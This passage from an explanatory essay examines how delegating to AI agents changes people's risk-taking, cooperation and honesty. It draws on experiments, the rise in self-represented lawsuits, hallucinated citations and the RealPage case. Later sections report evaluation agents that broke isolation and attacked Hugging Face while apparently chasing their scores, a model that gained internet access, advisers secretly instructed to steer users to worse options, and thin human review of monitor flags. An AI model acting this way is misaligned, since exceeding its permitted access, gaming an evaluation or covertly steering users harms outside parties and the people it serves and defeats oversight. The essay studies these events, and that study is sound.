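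The model's choices depended heavily on the wording. When DeAngelo and colleagues replaced the names Stag and Hare with "Option A" and "Option B", the model chose the risky option 1% of the time for itself and 3% for a pair. When they told the model it was a man, it chose the risky option 79% of the time for itself and 56% for a pair. When they told it that it was a woman, the rates were 63% and 18%. With either gender instruction, the model was more cautious when responsible for someone else, as people had been.

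The experiment shows that this model was inconsistent in taking risks with other people's money, not that AI agents are reckless with it. An irrelevant phrase could change the model's behaviour more than responsibility did. DeAngelo and colleagues tested only one model, and newer ones may be more consistent. People aren't entirely consistent either. In another study that DeAngelo and colleagues cite, people sometimes took more risk for others than for themselves.

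Choosing Stag also turned out well. When the model chose Stag for a pair, it earned an average of about 8.9, more than the safe 8, because it was playing against a copy of itself and the two rarely made different choices. Stag would have earned less against a less predictable opponent.

### Fifty analysts and a coin toss

If an agent has its own default attitude to risk, a principal who reviews its work might be expected to correct for that attitude. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial that tested whether experts do this. Fifty professional analysts used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to assess an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative, then recommended either extending the programme to every farm or ending it.

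The analysis required four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For example, an analyst could measure crop yield per hectare or relative to operating costs (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). The researchers randomly assigned the agent an option to favour for each choice and for the final recommendation. The agent had to argue honestly for the assigned option, and the analysts didn't know it had been told to favour one.

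In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time across four methodological decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's.

The agent's leaning on the final question had a smaller direct effect, moving recommendations by 17 percentage points, which could be due to chance in a sample of 50. But its leanings on method also affected the result indirectly. In an analysis not planned in advance, the randomly assigned leanings correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

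The German technology site KIberblick (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, gives details that help explain the deference. In 77% of decisions the agent stated its view before the analyst had taken a position. In 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Even analysts who already had a view switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed.

Both options were reasonable, so an analyst lost little by accepting the agent's choice and might have resisted a bad one. Participants knew the statistical methods but not farming, and the researchers had told the agent to take a side. Ordinary agents also seem to favor certain options, though. Without that instruction, the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

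A separate experiment suggests that people may also accept worse advice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study of 233 people who consulted AI advisers about purchases and personal problems. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. In the financial scenarios, these advisers shifted preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points, and at least about four in five participants still called them helpful.

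Following an agent can still make work safer. In the Anthropic trial, 55% of the analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), in *AI悄悄“带偏”专家*. The results were less favourable in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma and colleagues, 2026), in which 20 professionals took a data-science test with an AI agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. The participants chose how much to delegate, so weaker analysts may have delegated more. Experts more often checked the agent's work and finished less of the test.

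### The same instruction, a different risk

Extending a programme that may not work is a gamble with the cooperative's money, although the Anthropic trial didn't measure risk directly. A coin toss could have given the cooperative's board a bolder or more cautious recommendation, even if the board's own view of how much to gamble stayed the same.

The same can happen when a company replaces the model behind an agent. Suppose the firm with the pushy sales campaign tells its AI agent to write persuasive messages. The campaign still brings in 100 and takes 5 in effort, and it has a 1% chance of causing 20,000 in damage. The expected harm is 200, so society loses 105. A new model follows the same instruction more aggressively and raises the chance to 1.5%, which increases the expected harm to 300 and society's loss to 205. If the new model is more careful and lowers the chance to 0.25%, the expected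 harm falls to 50 and society gains 45.

The firm's wishes, its conscience and its share of the harm are the same in all three cases. It continues the campaign because it doesn't know about the more aggressive messages. If it knew, it would expect to pay 120 in damages and would cancel. An outsider who saw the harm rise after the firm changed its agent might wrongly conclude that its managers had become reckless. To tell whether the agent or the managers caused the increase, a researcher would have to give several models the same instruction and, separately, check whether principals change their instructions when they delegate.

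Shared leanings also make mistakes happen together. Suppose 100 cooperatives must each choose between two methods, one of which will prove misleading. If their analysts choose independently and are equally likely to pick either, about 50 cooperatives will get bad advice. If all the analysts follow the same agent, either none or all 100 will. The average number of mistakes is the same, but a lender to all 100 faces a real chance that they will all get into trouble at once.

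## When does delegation make people more cautious or cooperative?

People became more cooperative when they programmed self-driving cars in a study by Celso de Melo, Stacy Marsella and Jonathan Gratch, although the experiments on blame and cheating suggest that people often behave worse when they act through a machine. The result surprised the researchers. Earlier research on human go-betweens had led them to think that machine representatives "might make people more selfish", Gratch explained in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019).

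### Deciding in advance

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch's 2019 study began with 96 Americans, recruited online, who played a ten-round game in groups of four. In each round, a player's imaginary car stopped and the player chose whether to run the air conditioning for comfort or leave it off for the environment. The game was a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by being selfish, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if nobody is selfish than if everyone is. Half the players decided in the moment and the other half programmed the decision in advance.

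Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that players who programmed the car were significantly more likely to turn the air conditioning off, whether they had described themselves as selfish or generous.

Four more experiments brought the total to 1,225 people. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that programming made the immediate reward less prominent to people, so they cooperated more. They still cooperated more when they could reprogram the car partway through, and when the game had nothing to do with cars. Gratch's explanation is that people who have to think through their choices beforehand give more weight to fairness and cooperation, while people who decide from moment to moment follow their self-interest.

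A Chinese study, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation*, also found more cooperation among people who programmed the car in advance. When the car came with a preset choice that people could change, a more cooperative preset led to more cooperative final decisions. This matters because, as Carne notes, manufacturers or governments may program real cars.

Thinking ahead doesn't always make people unselfish, though. De Melo points out that people want other people's self-driving cars to save as many lives as possible, even at the driver's expense, but want their own car to protect the driver.

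### Is the machine necessary?

*Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports earlier bargaining experiments that tested two opposing predictions. Programming a machine might make people less fair, because it adds distance and people tend to treat distant strangers less fairly. Or it might make them fairer, because they have to write rules for every situation that could arise, including ones that look bad from the other side.

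Participants divided money with a partner who could reject the offer. In one version, a rejection left both sides with nothing. In the other, called the impunity game, the proposer kept their share anyway. Participants who acted through a machine offered more than those who dealt with the partner directly, and were more likely to reject unfair offers made to them.

De Melo and colleagues then asked some people to decide in advance, without a machine, how they would respond to each possible offer. Much like those who had used a machine, they rejected unfair offers more often. The effect therefore seems to come from deciding in advance rather than from the machine.

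Greater fairness can also make agreement harder to reach. In a longer negotiation against a partner who kept making unfair offers, people who had programmed a machine were less likely to make a deal. In several older studies of negotiation and trading, people designed programs that were more selfish than people usually are in person.

### A group that can lose its money

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a version of the *collective risk dilemma*, a game that measures both caution and cooperation. Six players each start with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared account. If the account reaches 120 units by the end, the players keep their remaining money. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose that money.

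Holding money back is a gamble that other players will make up the difference. A player who gives 2 units every round gives 20 in total and keeps 20, and six such players reach the target exactly. A player who gives nothing can keep all 40, but only if the other five give 24 each. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps an average of only 4.

Fernández Domingos and colleagues had some participants choose one of five simple programs to play for them, with strategies ranging from never contributing to always giving the maximum. Others set their own program's rules. Thirteen of the 15 groups that chose a ready-made program reached the target, as did 7 of the 8 that set their own rules and 8 of the 12 that played the game themselves.

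There are too few groups to show that delegation helped. Even if delegation made no difference, at least four of the seven failures would fall among the 12 in-person groups by chance about one time in six. The in-person groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two conditions.

In the collective risk dilemma, participants chose the most generous program more often than a model based on in-person play had predicted, and they less often chose the program that never contributed. But in Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber's dictator games, people tended to hire agents who shared less. A selfish agent costs its principal nothing in a dictator game, but it puts the principal's own money at risk in the collective risk dilemma.

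Delegation also made earnings more unequal, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Participants who had set their own program's rules were more willing to delegate again than those who had picked a ready-made program.

In another version, three people played alongside three programs taken from successful groups. Only 11 of these 16 groups reached the target, about the same share as all-human groups. In the groups that failed, 80% of the human players thought people had contributed more than the programs, although the programs had contributed slightly more.

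### Better intentions, more failures

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the benefit would last in a larger experiment, with 460 people in 115 groups of four. If a group missed its target of 80, its members faced a 50% chance of losing everything. At that risk, players average 20 each whether everyone gives nothing or everyone gives a fair share. Contributing reduces risk without raising average earnings, so it is the cautious choice.

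People who delegated wrote rules for how much to give, depending on what the other players had given and how much was in the account. They couldn't change the rules during the game. They contributed in more rounds than people who played in person, which suggests they wanted to be more careful. But their groups reached the target less often, in 42 of 71 cases compared with 37 of 44. Missing the target carried a 50% chance of loss, so delegators had about a 20% chance of losing their money, compared with 8% for people who played in person.

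The difference between delegating and playing in person depended on how many amounts players could choose from. With three options, groups that delegated put in more money than groups that played in person and succeeded about as often. With five options, about half of the groups that delegated succeeded, compared with 91% of those that played in person.

Terrucha and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of precision. With three options, groups that delegated put in an average of 92 units in the first game, 12 more than they needed, while other delegating groups fell short. A person who sees that the group is 4 units short in the last round can contribute them, but a program will do so only if its owner planned for that. Tom Lenaerts, who led the research, says in a statement from the Brussels university VUB that delegation works only if people keep thinking about how they configure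 these tools. An AI agent that can respond to unexpected events might avoid the problem, but neither experiment tested one.

The groups then played a second game they hadn't known about. People who had delegated and failed increased their contributions, whereas groups that had failed in person gave less than groups that had succeeded. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who decide in advance stay calmer, or see a selfish program as a mistake rather than a betrayal. But only seven in-person groups had failed, so the evidence that failure discouraged them is thin. Calm can also have other causes. In wargames, military planners retaliated less for a lost drone than for a lost crew.

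### Why do some designs produce cheating?

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) treats the effect of delegation on cooperation and honesty as an open question. Its co-authors include Lenaerts and Iyad Rahwan, who worked on the die-roll experiments. Evidence on delegation is also scarce. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) cites an analysis of over 100 experiments on people working with AI, only a few of which gave the AI authority to decide.

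| Experiment | What the principal decided | Who lost if the principal was selfish | Result compared with acting directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning game | An exact choice, in advance | The other players | More cooperation |
| Impunity game | An exact offer, in advance | A partner who couldn't retaliate | Fairer offers |
| Collective risk dilemma | A program or exact rules, in advance | The whole group, including the principal | More generous choices, but no reliable gain in success |
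| Die roll with written rules | Exact rules, in advance | The researchers | More cheating |
| Die roll with a dial | A general goal, in advance | The researchers | Much more cheating |
| Dictator game with ChatGPT | Whether to involve ChatGPT in the decision | A recipient who couldn't retaliate | Smaller gifts |

De Melo and colleagues tested timing directly and found that deciding in advance made people fairer, even without a machine. But timing can't explain the whole contrast, because people who wrote exact rules for the die-roll program also decided in advance, yet they cheated more than people who reported their own rolls.

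*Vague instructions.* Cheating fell when Engelmann and colleagues gave the dial blunter labels, but none of the cooperation experiments described here tested vague instructions. Players chose what the machine would do or the rules it would follow. People might contribute less in the collective risk dilemma if they could turn a dial towards "maximize my earnings", but this is conjecture.

None of these experiments varied the victim while keeping everything else the same, so they don't directly test whether people behave better when they can see who would be harmed. The results don't consistently fit that idea. People in the tax task were willing to cheat the Red Cross. The impunity game and the dictator game both had an identifiable partner who couldn't retaliate, yet acting through a machine made people more generous in the impunity game and less generous in the dictator game. This could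 be because the principal still chose the offer in the impunity game, while ChatGPT took part in the decision in the dictator game, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

Another possible explanation is that deciding in advance weakens the feelings people would have in the moment. In a hot car, people mainly want to cool down, and in a failing group they may be angry at those who don't contribute. When these feelings are weaker, people cooperate more. But the discomfort of lying holds back someone reporting a die roll in person, and when that feeling is weaker, people cheat more. In the decision rule, delegation would reduce the temptation in the first two cases and the moral cost, m, in the third.

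Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. To test it, a researcher could randomly assign people to act in person, decide in advance without a machine, write exact rules for a machine, or give a machine a general goal. Every group would play both the die-roll task and the collective risk dilemma.

For now, how a principal uses an AI agent gives some indication of which result to expect. A landlord who writes one rule for how the agent should treat every tenant who pays late is in much the same position as the people who programmed cars, while one who tells the agent each month to collect as much as possible is closer to the people who used the dial.

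### How the other side responds

Most of these experiments measure how the principal behaves, but delegation can also change how other people treat the principal. *Delegation to Humans and Algorithms in Financial Decision Making* (2026) studied this with a modified *trust game*. In the basic game, one player can entrust money to another, who decides how much to give back. In this version, a lender could either decide on a borrower's loan or delegate the decision to a person or an algorithm.

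Borrowers were less likely to repay when the lender had delegated the decision, and least likely when an algorithm had made it, even though the financial incentives were the same in each case. Borrowers said this was because the lender seemed to have made little effort. Lenders still preferred delegating to an algorithm over delegating to a person.

Suppose a lender makes loans of 100, on which borrowers owe 120. Deciding on each loan costs 5 in staff time, and an algorithm cuts this to 1. Each percentage point fall in the repayment rate costs the lender 1.2 per loan, so a fall of about 3.3 points would cancel the saving of 4. A lender who sees only the lower staff costs may miss this, or blame the extra defaults on a bad choice of borrowers. Each loan is then riskier, though the lender didn't want more risk. This isn't moral hazard, because the lender bears the loss. Real borrowers also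 have reasons to repay other than gratitude, such as protecting their credit record, so repayment may fall less outside the laboratory.

People also react this way outside lending. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes a study of five games in which people trusted and cooperated less when they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other person. They expected it to be selfish, so they offered less money and more often chose safer options, such as hunting hare in the stag hunt. As a result, both sides earned less.

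Machines can also change how people treat each other when both sides use them. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023), 300 people drove small robotic vehicles remotely, in pairs. Automatic braking made drivers more willing to give way, but they could stop returning the favour when they left the coordination to the machine.

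Principals may be able to reduce such reactions by making clear that the machine acts for a person. In *Social Preferences Towards Humans And Machines*, an experiment with 1,198 people, participants treated a machine partner much more generously when they knew that a human would receive its earnings. When nobody told them who received the money, they tended to believe whatever suited their own interests. In the lending experiment, however, borrowers repaid less even though the algorithm acted for a human lender.

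## What have people and firms done with AI agents outside the laboratory?

Anyone may sue in an American federal court without a lawyer, but this used to take a lot of work. The plaintiff must explain why the court can hear the case, allege enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss, and follow procedural rules that differ between types of case. A chatbot can now draft the complaint with very little work from the plaintiff, although filing it still costs $405. These lawsuits are therefore a good place to look for the effect of reducing the effort required to act (k in the decision rule). Courts had also counted them for decades before AI, so earlier filings can be used for comparison.

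Most of these plaintiffs probably use a chatbot to help draft their papers, then file them themselves. They delegate less than someone who gives an AI agent a whole task, so the lawsuits are mainly evidence about whether people act more often when acting takes less effort.

### Lawsuits without lawyers

In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) counted federal civil cases involving people who represent themselves (*pro se* litigants), excluding prisoners.

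| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | About 11% |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

By May, the count for 2026 had reached 29,323, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

Suits by self-represented plaintiffs rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025, while the number of self-represented defendants fell slightly. If lawyers had merely become harder to afford, more defendants should have gone without them too. The number of cases with lawyers on both sides also did not fall, so the increase doesn't seem to come just from people who would otherwise have hired lawyers.

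The types of cases involved also suggest that AI contributed to the growth in self-representation. Shah and Levy found that this growth was concentrated in areas such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure, where much of the work is writing a clear account of what happened. Self-representation hardly grew in patent and securities cases, which need long expert work after the complaint. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found a similar pattern in 2.8 million filings. The share of suits from self-represented plaintiffs was almost flat before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose by about 3 percentage points a year.

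None of this is a sound causal comparison, because everyone gained access to the same chatbots at about the same time, leaving no courts or people without AI to compare with. Shah and Levy don't claim to have measured AI's effect. They did check the complaints for AI text using a commercial detector, which flagged one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of a sample from early 2026. The 2026 sample included complaints by lawyers.

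Cohen-Sasson's own measure, based on stylistic features such as uniform sentence lengths, suggests that visible AI drafting accounts for only part of the growth. Self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of 4,152 suits a quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 afterwards, an increase equal to about 35% of the later suits. But the share of complaints that looked AI-written rose by only about 10 percentage points, even in the two large categories where self-representation grew most. Even if none of those extra complaints would have been filed without AI, they would explain less than a third of the increase. The rest may come from people who got advice from a chatbot and wrote the complaint in their own words, or from causes unrelated to AI.

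### Are the additional suits weaker?

Shah and Levy found little sign that the average lawsuit got weaker after ChatGPT came out. We would expect weaker suits if easier filing led people to bring cases they once thought not worth the trouble. Among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, judges dismissed about 60% before ChatGPT and 63% after. The share that settled rose from about 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%.

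Cohen-Sasson found that complaints with signs of AI drafting cited more legal authorities than others from the same period, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% compared with 53.6%). They were also no more likely to win, though only 47 of them had reached a clear judgment for either side.

The two results are compatible. If about 14% of complaints are AI-written and each is 7.5 percentage points more likely to be dismissed, the overall dismissal rate rises by only about 1 point. The gap also doesn't show that AI made anyone's case worse. Among plaintiffs with AI-like complaints, 79% were suing for the first time, compared with 70% of other plaintiffs, and inexperienced people may bring weaker cases however they write them.

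Self-represented plaintiffs lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, before they had AI to help them, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. A low success rate among recent suits by such plaintiffs is therefore not evidence that AI has made people reckless.

Whether there are now too many suits depends on how plaintiffs' gains compare with the burden on everyone else. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500, or roughly five additional dismissals for every two additional settlements. Some of those settlements compensate people who would otherwise have got nothing, while in others the defendant may have paid only to avoid the expense of fighting. A plaintiff named Zhong, who speaks English as a second language and has no legal training, called AI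 "a game changer" in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. Cohen-Sasson adds that being heard by a court can matter to people even if they lose.

The extra work falls largely on defendants and courts. By mid-2025, the average self-represented case produced 23.3 entries in the court's record in its first 180 days, up from 16.9 before AI. The average for cases with lawyers also rose, from 18.2 entries to 22.5. Because the number of self-represented cases grew too, their total entries per court rose by 158%. Cases did not yet take longer to finish, but only Congress can add federal judges to handle the extra work. *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports a law firm's finding that self-represented employment suits rose by 49% in a year.

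The plaintiff bears only a small part of these costs, so under the decision rule people may file too many suits. But they may have filed too few before AI, if some with good claims gave up because they couldn't manage the paperwork. Court records aren't enough to distinguish these possibilities, because a court may dismiss a suit either because the claim was bad or because a good claim was argued badly.

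### Citing cases that don't exist

Each AI-assisted filing may also carry a new risk, because chatbots sometimes invent court decisions or cite real cases for rulings they don't contain. Researchers call this hallucination. Someone then has to check the citations, and the court may have to hold a hearing about them.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court discusses material hallucinated by AI. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 2026 it listed 2,203, including 1,264 dated from 2026, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

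The legal-data company Vaquill analysed the American entries in October 2026. Self-represented litigants accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The database also includes warnings, so not all of these entries led to punishment. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the lawyers' cases. In the 158 lawyers' cases that recorded a sum of money, the median was $3,000 and the largest was over $110,000.

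These counts can't show that the average filing has become riskier. More people use AI, and judges and opponents have learned to look for its mistakes, so the number of entries would rise even if each AI-assisted filing were as reliable as before. But better models have not clearly solved the problem. *Commit or Abstain?* cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which false citations did not consistently become rarer, and GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version from mid-2024.

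Most self-represented litigants who file false citations have probably overestimated how reliable AI is. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) reports that courts have found these litigants often don't know AI can invent cases and can't afford the databases they would need to check its citations. Those who do know face little risk of a penalty. Federal courts received about 130,000 self-represented cases between October 2022 and May 2026. Even if all 885 entries came from these cases, courts would have written about false citations in fewer than 1% of them.

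Lawyers have less excuse for filing AI's work unchecked. In a widely publicised case in 2023, a New York court fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The judge found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, partly through "acts of conscious avoidance", which resemble the plausible deniability in the die-roll experiments. A lawyer who files an unchecked brief in 2026 saves hours of work and leaves the court and the other side to find the errors. Of all the court evidence, lawyers' unchecked briefs come closest to showing that cheaper delegation makes people less careful. But lawyers also filed careless briefs before AI, and nobody kept a comparable record of them.

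### Software that recommended the rent

The new suits may help people with good claims as well as burden defendants. The RealPage case is a clearer example of a principal who may have used software to gain at others' expense, although RealPage's product is a pricing program, not an AI agent.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to the managers of large apartment buildings. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and eight states sued it. They alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private information about their current leases, which the software pooled to recommend a rent for each apartment. Landlords could also set the software to accept its recommendations automatically. A landlord with empty apartments would normally have to cut rents to attract tenants from rivals, and the department argued that the shared information let landlords avoid this competition. It quoted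 one landlord who liked the product because it used other subscribers' data, and who added, "That's classic price fixing". RealPage denied breaking the law and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

In November 2025 the department announced a settlement of the case. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current private data to set rents, to train its models on competitors' private data only if it was at least a year old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

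If the allegations were true, landlords chose more harmful conduct, and at least one understood what the software was doing. Landlords have always wanted higher rents, and a few could have agreed on prices by telephone. But coordinating thousands of rents every day that way would have taken enormous effort, and the people involved could hardly have told themselves it was legal. The software reduced the effort and probably made coordinating feel less wrong, since each landlord only had to accept a recommendation.

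The alleged harm came from pooling rivals' information rather than from delegation itself. A human consultant who used landlords' private records to set every rent in a city could have done the same damage, more slowly. The settlement is consistent with this distinction, since it still allows landlords to let software set their prices. Such software can also make prices respond faster to demand. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found that buildings using it raised rents more than others in booms and lowered them more in slumps, and that rents were higher in areas where more landlords used it.

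### Agents that attacked another company

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. According to the public broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the agents to hack as part of the test, but not to attack another company's servers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation would score them.

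OpenAI apparently misjudged its agents. It had nothing to gain from the break-in at Hugging Face, which had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. The incident surprised OpenAI's officials, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputes that this was an honest mistake. He sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it knowingly developed advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). According to the complaint, OpenAI officials told the state that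 the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack helps explain why it took the risk, and also matters to the lawsuit. If OpenAI had good reason to think its test was secure, it underestimated the expected harm, much as Knight Capital did. If it knew the danger and spent too little on containment because outsiders would suffer most of the damage, that would be moral hazard. The dates of the 80 incidents therefore matter more than their number, since OpenAI could have learned only from those before July. A company can also underestimate a danger because of moral hazard, since it has less reason to investigate a danger that mostly threatens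 others.

OpenAI would probably have tested its models' hacking skills even if each test had cost far more, because it needs to know how dangerous they are before releasing them. Cheap agents are more likely to have affected the scale of the test. Few companies would pay 1,200 human hackers to take part in one, and those hackers would know that attacking an outside company could send them to prison. That threat did not deter the agents, so OpenAI lost a safeguard that human testers would have provided without being asked. Bonta argues that the company must answer for this. "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines," he said (quoted in Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

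### An intrusion on purpose

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral sent AI agents to break into Anthropic's systems. Its researchers said the agents entered the company's business systems in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but not its models' weights, its source code or users' conversations. It said Cathedral had exaggerated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. Cathedral said it had followed security research standards.

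Unlike OpenAI, Cathedral chose its target, so the intrusion did not result from misjudging what the agents would do. A startup gains publicity by demonstrating a security flaw in another company's systems, but the customers whose details are exposed have no say in it. They may still benefit if the company with the flaw fixes it before a criminal finds it.

Security researchers were probing other companies' systems long before AI agents, and Cathedral might have tried this intrusion by hand. Agents let a small team try more targets. If the effort falls from weeks to half a day, a team that once chose its targets carefully could test dozens, and each test would carry some risk of exposing private data. We can't tell from one intrusion whether this is happening. A count of unauthorised tests before and after agents became common would be better evidence, but most failed tests never become public.

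### Slowing down after an incident

OpenAI has also shown restraint. In August, after the Hugging Face attack, it said it would slow development of new models while it overhauled its research and training systems. From 20 September to 1 October, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Frontier training has since run without a live internet connection, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

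A pause sets back a company competing to build the best model, so these decisions show that cheap agents don't make a company indifferent to danger. They also fit the view that OpenAI had misjudged its agents and corrected its estimate once it saw what they could do. But OpenAI's own expected losses had also risen. By late August, Alabama had opened an investigation, a group of states had written to the company, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. In the decision rule, OpenAI's estimate of L and its share of the harm, s, had both gone up, and either increase could explain the pause.

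The September pause is better evidence of caution than the August slowdown, because it followed a lapse in containment rather than an attack on another company, but it was short. The company's behavior after a long period without incidents or lawsuits would test whether its caution lasts.

### What companies say about handing over decisions

Companies that build AI now delegate much of their own work to it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report by the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. AI agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that agents lead, rather than assist with, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

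Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and people read only about 50 of them. Safety therefore depends on how well one AI system catches another's mistakes. The company isn't necessarily taking less care than before, because the monitors examine far more activity than human reviewers could.

Pistillo and colleagues found that the companies still leave their largest decisions, such as whether to begin an expensive training run or release a model, to senior staff. If this continues, agents may cause more mistakes in daily work without making the companies bolder in their biggest choices. The report warns that this could soon change. It also argues for more government oversight, so it gives more attention to signs of lost control than to signs of caution.

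Companies outside the AI industry disclose much less. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies to see which of 24 AI risks they acknowledged. Of the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. The sample omits several leading AI developers because they were not publicly listed.

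If a company's annual report doesn't mention a risk, that is only weak evidence that the company is reckless. It may manage the risk without publishing anything about it, just as another company may publish a careful statement and do nothing. The reports also don't show whether managers approve riskier projects when an agent will carry them out. To find out, a company would need to compare similar proposals assigned to agents and to employees, and none appears to have published such a comparison.

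Supervision measurably slows AI agents down. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic's estimate that sessions with its Claude models spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person to respond. If the agents never had to wait, the same work could finish in a fifth of the time. Some of that waiting happens because the person is away, but some of it is the time a person takes to check the work before letting the agent continue. As agents get faster, these checks take up a larger share of the total time, so a company in a race has a growing reason to remove the checks.

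## Can liability, insurance and design put the cost back on the principal?

In the example that introduced the decision rule, a firm ran a harmful sales campaign because an AI agent had cut its total cost to 95, below its gain of 100. The firm expected to pay 40% of an expected harm of 200, or 80. It would hold back again if it expected to pay more than 42.5%. At 50%, for example, its total cost would be 5 + 10 + 100 = 115.

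If the agent took as much work to use as the old method, that would also stop the campaign, but it would keep the shopkeeper from opening a useful online shop. Requiring principals to pay for a larger share of the harm affects only the firm, because the shopkeeper already bears the whole loss.

That share depends on how often victims recover damages, as well as on the law. If victims trace the harm to the principal, win in court and collect the money only half the time, a firm that is legally liable for all the harm still expects to pay for only 50% of it.

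### Employees, carelessness and strict liability

Employers must usually pay for harm that their employees wrongfully cause at work, even if the employers did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this *vicarious liability*. It normally doesn't cover independent contractors, so a firm can sometimes avoid it by hiring a contractor for dangerous work.

Unlike an employee or a contractor, an AI agent owns nothing and can't be sued, so courts have to attribute the harm to a person or a company. They can treat whatever the agent does as the principal's own conduct, or they can ask whether the principal was negligent, meaning it failed to take reasonable care in choosing, instructing or supervising the agent. Under negligence, victims have to prove carelessness, which is hard when they can't see how the agent works and nobody has settled how much checking is reasonable. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack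 Balkin proposed in 2024 that courts should measure an AI system's behaviour against an objective standard, since it has no intentions to examine, and hold the people behind it responsible.

*Strict liability* requires no proof of fault. American courts apply it to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives.

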